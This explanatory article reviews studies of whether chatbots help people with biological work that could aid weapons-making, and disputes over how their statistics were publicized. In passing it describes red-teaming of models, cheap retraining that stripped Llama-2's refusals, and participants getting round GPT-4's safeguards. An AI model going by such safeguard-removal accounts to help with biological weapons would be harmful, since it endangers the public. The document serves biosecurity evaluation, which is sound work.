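# Disputes over how studies of AI assistance with biological weapons have been interpreted and publicized

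## What does a biological uplift study measure?

Biological uplift studies test whether an AI chatbot makes people better at biological work that is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. University groups, AI developers and a US national laboratory have run them since 2023. Developers use the results when deciding how strict a new model's safeguards should be. People also cite the same results in newspapers, official risk assessments and legislative debates, often to support opposite conclusions.

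*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices, people with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025. In the chatbot group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

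Some readers took this as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes both views. Newer models may already have removed the obstacle if it was model quality, but better chatbots may not soon remove it if it is tacit knowledge. Both interpretations are based on nine people who finished, four with chatbots and five without.

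### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison, as does *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) for the narrower case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Because uplift is a difference, a study must measure both people with the model and a control group without it.

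*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience of a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological material, tried to complete a routine three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, with some help from an expert, four of the five with ChatGPT had finished and three of the five without it. The uplift from the chatbot is at most the difference between the groups, not the ChatGPT group's whole success rate, and with ten people even that difference may be due to chance.

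A study's result also depends on what the control group can use. In most trials, that is the whole web except for chatbots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, instead describes a trial with 20 participants that compared plans written with its Beam model to plans written with an existing rival, Kimi K3. This comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam would add anything to what available models already provide, but it can't show how much more either model helps than a search engine.

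Researchers also disagree about what "better" should mean. Romero-Severson and colleagues call uplift poorly defined and want each study to start by specifying who might misuse the model. That choice could determine whether success means simply finishing or also depends on the quantity and purity of the product.

### Five kinds of evidence

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful answers out of a model, is the weakest evidence of uplift. Gupta and colleagues grant that it can prove a dangerous capability exists, but they think it gives no stable basis for judging whether a model makes non-experts in general more capable. Red-teaming usually has no control group, and the user is an expert who knows what to ask next and can spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack both abilities.

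A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, gives every model the same test, and developers can rerun it for each new model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces one such test, says good design requires a precisely specified human baseline, because without one nobody can interpret a score as a change from the status quo. Even with a baseline, the score measures the model's performance, not the performance of a person using it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial by Hong and colleagues, compares the difference between the two to that between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

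In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a co-author of that trial, explains that developers could once point to models scoring below experts on benchmarks to help rule out a danger. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer offer that reassurance. By early 2025, one model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions. The loss of this reassurance is a reason to run better studies, but it doesn't prove that the danger now exists.

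In some studies, people write plans that experts then grade. The largest such trial, by Gupta and colleagues, had 527 participants across the four CBRN domains, 139 of them in biology. Participants had no degree in the field but, except in the nuclear group, needed to have taken a relevant college course. They spent up to six hours writing a plan for a hypothetical attack, with or without an unreleased model. One group later revised its plans with the model's help. Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, with more added where they disagreed. The graders did not know whether the writer had used the model.

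A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological domain met that bar, and biology showed the least cause for concern. Requiring both comparisons proved sensible, because in at least one domain the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, or could have, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work.

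Computer-based trials with people score answers as right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some, and found that those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This is strong evidence that chatbots help novices with computer-based tasks involving knowledge, reasoning and design, but it does not cover laboratory work.

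Wet-lab trials test the hands-on work that written tests leave out. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a written test would probably have missed. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, concludes that a protocol can be correct on paper and still fail when a novice can't turn it into the right small actions.

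Laboratory trials also have limits. Hong and colleagues used a relatively safe stand-in for the work of concern and supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up. Righetti points out that the trial measured both what the models could do and how well the participants used them, and practised users might have got more from the same models. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous requests, calls uplift studies too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves. Righetti disputes the expense, putting the eight-week trial at $1.9 million against $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but concedes that uplift studies are slow, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

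This ranking is by type of evidence, and sample size can change the order. A laboratory trial with ten people is closer to reality than a planning trial with 139, but its results are much less precise. Results from different types of study also can't be converted into one another, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates across types at all. It proposes separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Zhang and colleagues reported a fourfold gain in the same month that Hong and colleagues reported a flat result. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) observes that these findings don't conflict, because the first concerns knowledge and planning and the second concerns physical work.

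### What a null result can and cannot show

Suppose that 20 people try a task with a chatbot and 20 try it without. Four succeed with the chatbot and two without it. The success rate is twice as high with the chatbot, but if the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in three. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. This is therefore a null result, meaning a comparison with no statistically significant difference.

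A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the invented example, it runs from cutting the success rate by more than half to raising it almost tenfold. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it has little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If chatbots raised success from 10% to 20%, a study with 20 people in each group would detect the increase less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 people in each group.

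Real trials have the same problem. Hong and colleagues report an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate on the three core tasks, and they estimate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Walsh (2024) had already warned readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* not to treat the first null results as conclusive.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, after a 20-person comparison of the two that included one marked outlier and produced no statistically significant result. That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because two models that both helped a great deal could also produce similar results.

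### Four questions that the disputes run together

Disputes over biological uplift studies involve four different questions: whether the model can give accurate information about the material, whether it helps a person do the task, whether that help contributes to completing a harmful act, and how much the total risk changes. People on both sides often answer one of these questions and write as if they had answered another.

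In these studies, a model's knowledge did not always improve its users' work. In the biology part of the trial by Gupta and colleagues, graders rated 19% of the model-assisted cases as containing expert-level instruction, but the participants' plans showed no material gain. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could offer. Readers who cite the virology scores or the unfinished laboratory tasks can therefore disagree while both having their facts right.

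No ethical trial can directly test whether AI help with a task carries over to a completed harmful act. Researchers can only measure parts of the process, using safe substitutes. Someone who must succeed at every step gains little from help with one if another remains nearly impossible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this pattern in the current evidence, with large uplift in access to information but low, uncertain uplift across the full process.

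Total risk also depends on factors these trials leave out, such as how many people would try, who they are and what obstacles they face. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool their skills and put the same information to practical use. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

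The best available estimates of how uplift relates to risk are judgements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in mid-2025. They associated a finding of fivefold uplift in that repeat with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they did not assume that risk rises in proportion to uplift.

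### How much evidence there is

The table lists the main studies by publication date. The column of models matters most for anyone using the results now, because a finding about GPT-4 doesn't show what current models can do. The entries for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic follow the comparison by Gupta and colleagues.

| Published | Study | Models tested | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
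| 2024 | RAND | Models of summer 2023 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 100 | Written answers | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 8–10 per group | Written plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's |
| December 2025 | Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | 10 | Wet lab | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt; too few to test |
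| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 | Wet lab | 5.2% against 6.6%; not significant |
| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| July 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | An unreleased model | 139 in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
| November 2026 | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam, against Kimi K3 | 20 | Written plans | Not significant |

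Few studies have measured biological uplift, although governments and companies treat the question as urgent. A literature review from mid-2026, which did not claim to be exhaustive, gathered 20 papers and counted 11 controlled trials among them. Only two of those trials took place in a wet lab, and neither involved people with real bench experience. Gupta and colleagues list one more laboratory trial, which Anthropic ran in 2025 with eight participants. Of the ten earlier studies in their comparison, only two had at least 100 participants.

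## How did the studies of 2023 and 2024 come to support opposite conclusions?

The first experiments on chatbots and biological weapons used models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Those models are long superseded, so the results show nothing about what a current model can do. But many current arguments over uplift research go back to three of these studies. All three were small, and their designs differed in ways that made it easy for readers to talk past each other.

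### A hackathon about future models

One early dispute concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but once its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public, other people can undo that training. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tried to show what could happen as a result.

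Gopal and colleagues organised a hackathon at MIT in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They asked participants to make their pretended bad intentions obvious. Participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the other, which developers had retrained to ignore its safety training, almost always tried to answer. The researchers treated the ordinary version as a stand-in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the altered version as a stand-in for the same model with those safeguards removed.

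No participant got all the necessary information, though one came very close. When participants had missed something, the researchers asked the altered model about it themselves, and it could supply the answer each time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers already had a checklist of what to look for. Participants had no checklist and lost a lot of time to made-up citations and false claims.

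The comparison between the two versions supports the conclusion that removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap. The retraining cost about $200, while renting the computing power to train Llama 2 from scratch would cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. But the hackathon can't show uplift, because nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. Participants could also search the web while using the chatbots, so their successes don't show how much the chatbots contributed.

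Gopal and colleagues were mostly making a forecast. They wrote that current models were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but that future models would be. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. Anticipating the objection that the information was already online, they argued that chatbots make it quicker and easier to judge which ideas are feasible. That may well be true, but they had not tested it by comparing a chatbot with a search engine.

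### Where the citations led

Late in 2023, a critic of this research checked the biology-related citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. The critic was looking for evidence that a chatbot supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

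The citations didn't provide either. The only experiment on the question was an earlier exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots. It had no comparison group, and some of the researchers who ran it later ran the hackathon. The most direct support came from statements by Anthropic, whose outside experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone. That is the right comparison, but Anthropic had not published the data, so outsiders couldn't see how it had reached that judgement. The critic counted this as some evidence, but not enough to base a law on.

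The hackathon study appeared while the critic was still writing, and the audit took it as a test of whether newer research was any better. It had the same gap. (The audit also accused the main funder of this work of paying for a foregone conclusion, which is a separate matter from whether the experiments were sound.)

One of the hackathon paper's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said the team had discussed adding a search-only group before the event and decided against it. The author agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one the paper doesn't show that current open-weight models significantly raise the risk. But the author stood by the forecast, arguing that a chatbot is useful because it works as a cheap expert tutor, whether or not the facts are in a textbook. The author asked whether doubters would bet on chatbots having practically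 no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years.

The critic answered that users can get the same kind of tutoring on ordinary laboratory questions from closed models, as long as they phrase the questions innocently. If so, the tutoring argument is not a reason to restrict open weights in particular.

The critic was right about the experiment, but the forecast is harder to dismiss. Later trials found that mid-2025 models made novices far more accurate on computer-based biology problems, which fits the tutoring argument better than anything the hackathon measured. In 2023, though, the forecast rested on the general trend in AI, and the hackathon added little evidence for it. One weakness of the audit, which the critic later admitted, was that it gave too little attention to the difference between current and future models. The policy paper said in a footnote that it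 did not claim existing models were already too risky, so even a well-run study that found no uplift from Llama 2 would not have refuted it.

### RAND before and after its control group

Around the same time RAND, an American policy research organisation, seemed to change its mind. In October 2023 it published interim findings from an exercise in which researchers posed as attackers and questioned chatbots. RAND wrote in its newsletter, under the title *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), that the chatbots could produce concerning outputs that might help in planning an attack, but that it was not yet known whether these outputs went beyond the harmful information already online.

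Readers could easily overlook that second sentence. Gopal and colleagues cited the interim report as agreeing with their results. *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, an entry on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, summarises the report as showing that the models gave "actionable planning guidance", although the entry also lists the real-world effect as an open question.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full results in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The main comparison split 12 teams of three across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. The researchers multiplied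 the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that good logistics could not make up for very poor biology.

Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No team's plan was good enough to work.

The final report also reprints excerpts from the troubling chatbot conversations, including both examples from RAND's October newsletter. But Mouton and colleagues now call such outputs "unfortunate" and say that they generally mirror information available online. By January, RAND had added a comparison with teams that had no chatbot, and the same answers looked less alarming.

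A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues write that they could have detected a change of roughly one point. That is about the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant, so they would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time.

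Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than whether they had a chatbot, which made a small effect even harder to see. Two extra teams that had chatbots but little experience of biology or AI came last and third from last. Another team, added late, had members skilled at getting round safeguards and scored highest of all 15, but the researchers attributed its success to diligent reading of the scientific literature. That team was also scored without the group discussion in which the experts had lowered most other teams' scores.

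The chatbots' refusals also matter, because one of the two models RAND tested refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. RAND didn't test any model with its safeguards removed, which was the case that worried Gopal and colleagues. The hackathon used such a model but, unlike RAND's study, had no control group, so the two studies didn't really contradict each other.

Mouton and colleagues say that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", even though their key findings include that attack planning was beyond the abilities of the models they tested. The wording became firmer as the result was publicized. According to RAND's abstract, the models "did not measurably change the risk", which is fair. RAND's newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), says that the study suggests today's models "do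 not increase" it, which turns a failure to detect a difference into a finding that there is none. The next day, Lizka (2024) shared the study on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that later models might yet close the knowledge gap.

A year later, two other RAND researchers reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Citing "RAND" on this question is therefore ambiguous unless the citation specifies the paper and the models.

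### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

Within a week of RAND's January announcement, OpenAI published a trial that had a control group and, for some participants, a model that didn't refuse to answer. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course completed five written tasks, each covering a different stage of creating a biological threat. Half of the experts and half of the students had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

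On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Neither group worked faster with the model. After a statistical correction, none of the differences was significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

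The gain with GPT-4 was larger for experts than for students, possibly because experts know what to ask. But the two groups also used different models. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The trial can't show whether the experts' larger gain came from their expertise, the missing safeguards, or chance.

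### Did a statistical correction hide the effect?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had under-reported the danger by analysing its data wrongly. He objected to the statistical correction it had used.

The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, addresses the real risk that running many tests will produce a false alarm. If there is no effect, one test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one, and fifty have over a 90% chance. The correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance at 5% or less. With ten tests, each has to pass a threshold of 0.5%.

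The price is that real effects become harder to detect. How much harder depends on the size of the groups, and OpenAI's were small to begin with. Statisticians often measure effects in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance of one person's score from the average. For two groups of 25, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the ordinary two-sided 5% threshold is

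(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and √(2/25) is the uncertainty in the difference between two groups of 25. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is big. If scores follow a bell curve, it would put almost four-fifths of the chatbot users above the average person without a chatbot. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with the same reliability would take about 64 people per group. OpenAI tested only for an improvement (a one-sided test), which lowers the 0.8 to about 0.7.

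So the trial could reliably detect only large effects even before the correction. The table shows how adding a correction affects detection of an effect of 0.8 standard deviations with 25 people per group.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Corrected threshold for each test | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | about 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | about 46% |
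| 50 | 92% | 0.1% | about 27% |

OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it corrected for. It compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes fifty comparisons if it counted them all.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the question. Someone who looks through fifty comparisons and reports that GPT-4 helps with one particular task should correct for the other forty-nine. Someone who planned from the start to ask only whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate overall needs just one test. Marcus argues that answering this second question was the whole purpose of the trial. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do when the same people complete all five tasks.

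Marcus is right on this central point, and OpenAI more or less concedes it. OpenAI writes in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It doesn't specify whether this applies to experts, students or both. OpenAI also acknowledges that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. Its stated aim was to provide an early warning, so it was odd to choose a correction that reduces false alarms but misses more real effects.

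OpenAI measured five outcomes and doesn't say whether it chose total accuracy as the main one before seeing the data. If it didn't, a significant result on total accuracy is somewhat weaker evidence. Marcus proposed a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the question.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If a few of the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would tend to do better on every task, so the five results are not independent.

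Marcus also points out that on one task 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and suggests that the model made experts four times as likely to succeed. But even if GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five high scorers would be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. He also chose that task from a table of ten comparisons, and the correction is meant for exactly that situation.

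He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test. The current version of the appendix names the test and reports that a second method gave the same answer.

The objection therefore removes the best reason for reading the trial as evidence of no effect, but it does not show that GPT-4 was dangerous. The data favour a modest real gain in the accuracy of written answers, at least among experts using a model that did not refuse requests. The size of that gain is very uncertain.

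### One trial, several readings

Readers could find support for different conclusions in OpenAI's write-up. In the summary, OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". In the discussion, it wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats. The first claim is harder to defend because "at most" suggests an upper limit, whereas the 0.88-point gain for experts was the trial's best estimate, and the true figure could have been higher or lower.

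One writer on an AI safety forum began a summary of the trial by saying its results were similar to those of RAND's study, which the writer described as finding that chatbots had no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons. Further down, the writer said more carefully that the trial was too small to detect small effects, that the safeguards had probably held the students back, and that models didn't yet have a strong effect. The last claim is still slightly too strong, because a trial of this size would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. The writer added a note about Marcus's criticism after a commenter raised it.

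*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, was less cautious. It called GPT-4 "no more risky than online search" and welcomed the finding as a counter to the fears spread by "AI alarmists". It reported the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points accurately but treated them as zero because they were not statistically significant. This is a common mistake in reading null results, and it was easier to make here because the statistical correction was part of the reason the gains fell short of significance.

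Marcus, responding partly to news coverage that had presented "at most" as reassuring, read the same figures as "plenty of reason to be concerned". He also argued that even a tiny increase in risk matters when the possible harm is a pandemic, and that a result for GPT-4 could not be assumed to apply to GPT-5. Both points are sound, but they would be just as sound if the trial had found no gain.

Walsh thought even "mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" might overstate the result, because the participants had looked up information and had not created anything. He made the same complaint about RAND's conclusion, since RAND had tested only planning. His objection therefore weakens both the worrying result and the reassuring one.

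Walsh also noticed that OpenAI's scoring gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so someone who made a single early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This discards information about what people learned from the model, though there is a case for it, since a real attempt would fail at the first missing step.

OpenAI admitted it didn't know how large a gain in access to information would be dangerous. Marcus called 0.88 points "a lot" and OpenAI called it mild, but neither had a way to convert points on a written test into a change in the chance of an attack.

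## Did the 2026 laboratory trial show that chatbots do not help novices?

No. The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices a very large advantage in the laboratory, but it can't distinguish a modest advantage from none. It is still the best evidence available. Unlike in the RAND and OpenAI studies, participants had to produce physical samples that either passed or failed a test.

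### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Two grant-making bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for it. About four-fifths of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, though few had done much practical work. They attended 39 four-hour sessions.

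Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The core tasks were growing cells, cloning and producing the virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and could try as often as they liked.

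All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to the chatbot group and 76 to the internet-only group. The chatbot group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using chatbots and seeing AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

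The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each one came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original mark. They made this change before they knew who had been in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

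### Nine finishers

Four participants in the chatbot group and five in the internet group finished. Hong and colleagues tested only whether chatbots helped, using a one-sided test, and reported a P-value of 0.759. This means that if the chatbots made no difference, a result at least as favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

The chatbot group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had finished. But for its lead to be statistically significant, it would have needed 13 finishers to the internet group's five, a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

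The researchers had planned for a much easier set of tasks. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish. With success rates like those, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In the event the internet group managed 6.6%, and when so few people succeed, a study needs far more of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% threshold, the number needed in each group is

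(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320.

The first term uses the same two figures as the calculation for OpenAI's trial. The second measures how much the two success rates would vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the study is meant to detect. With the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, the required number falls to about 250 participants per group, but the trial had 77 in one group and 76 in the other.

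### Task by task

The results for the separate tasks look better for the chatbots.

| Task | Chatbot group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell growing comes closest, with a P-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at cell growing, compared with 63% of the other group, with a P-value of 0.025. The chatbot group also reached the cell-growing target about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

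Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because, they argued, each task measures a different skill. If they had applied the Bonferroni correction that caused the argument over OpenAI's trial, the significance threshold for the four tasks they tested as secondary outcomes would have been 1.25%, and the result for cell growing would not have met it. Marcus's objection to that correction applies here too. The gain in cell growing is probably real, but this evidence is not enough to be certain.

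The chatbot group did better on most tasks but didn't have more people complete all the core tasks, largely because of cloning. Fourteen people in the chatbot group produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of those fourteen had completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the nine.

Active Site also broke the tasks into smaller steps and reported that the chatbot group did better on 16 out of 17. The preprint's figure is 21 out of 22, evidently because it divides the tasks into more steps. In both counts the only exception is the final step of cloning.

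This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a group that starts out ahead tends to stay ahead at every later step. The count also depends on where the researchers set the mark for completing a step. Ten people in each group reached the halfway mark that the researchers had registered in advance for virus production, but the step analysis used an easier mark.

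A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps is more useful. In that model, the probability that chatbots helped people get further is between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks after pipetting. This favours a real effect on partial progress. The effect would matter if people who got further in eight weeks would have finished with more time, but the trial ended too early to show whether they would.

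### How large could the effect be?

Active Site's public summary puts the uplift for an average novice at between 0.69 and 2.4 times. The preprint supports this range (the upper end is rounded from 2.35) but also contains two other ranges.

| What the estimate covers | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the nine finishers alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from a model that pools all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
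| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The pooled model changes the best estimate for the core tasks from a loss of 21% to a gain of 32% without any new data. It assumes that a chatbot's effects on different tasks are similar, so the good results for cell growing and virus production raise the estimate for the whole set. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. This is a reasonable way to get more information from a small trial, but Hong and colleagues chose it afterwards, when they knew how few people had finished. The narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption that effects are similar across tasks, which Active Site doesn't mention in the summary.

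All three ranges include both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. A 2.35-fold uplift would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 15.5%, which many people would call large. The fivefold uplift that forecasters associated with a doubling of outbreak risk is well above every range. The trial is therefore evidence against an effect that large from these models, but it is much less informative about smaller effects.

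### Bad hands or bad advice?

*From Protocol to Pipette* supports the tacit-knowledge explanation. It describes manual dexterity and familiarity with equipment as barriers that remain while the intellectual ones fall. It also points out that those barriers would largely disappear if trained staff or an automated laboratory did the bench work. Neither of the two trials it discusses covered that case.

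Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot group became less convinced that chatbots were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

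The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of each group succeeded, and of the core tasks, this was where the chatbot group had its clearest lead. Cloning, where the chatbots gave no advantage, began with a problem that participants could solve on a computer. They had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to combine and which method to use. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often got such details wrong. The chatbot group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

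In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND, looked more closely at this step. Staff at both organisations had helped design or run the trial. In the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the chatbot group requested materials for cloning, 56 requested the right ones, and 12 of those 56 succeeded. Taken at face value, this means that 21% of the people who had the right materials succeeded, and most of the failures seem to have happened during the lab work.

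But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to establish what they had combined in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 whose plan could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 41%.

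In cloning, more than half of the people who requested materials ended with a plan that could not have worked, no matter how skillfully they carried it out. This is good evidence that lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle.

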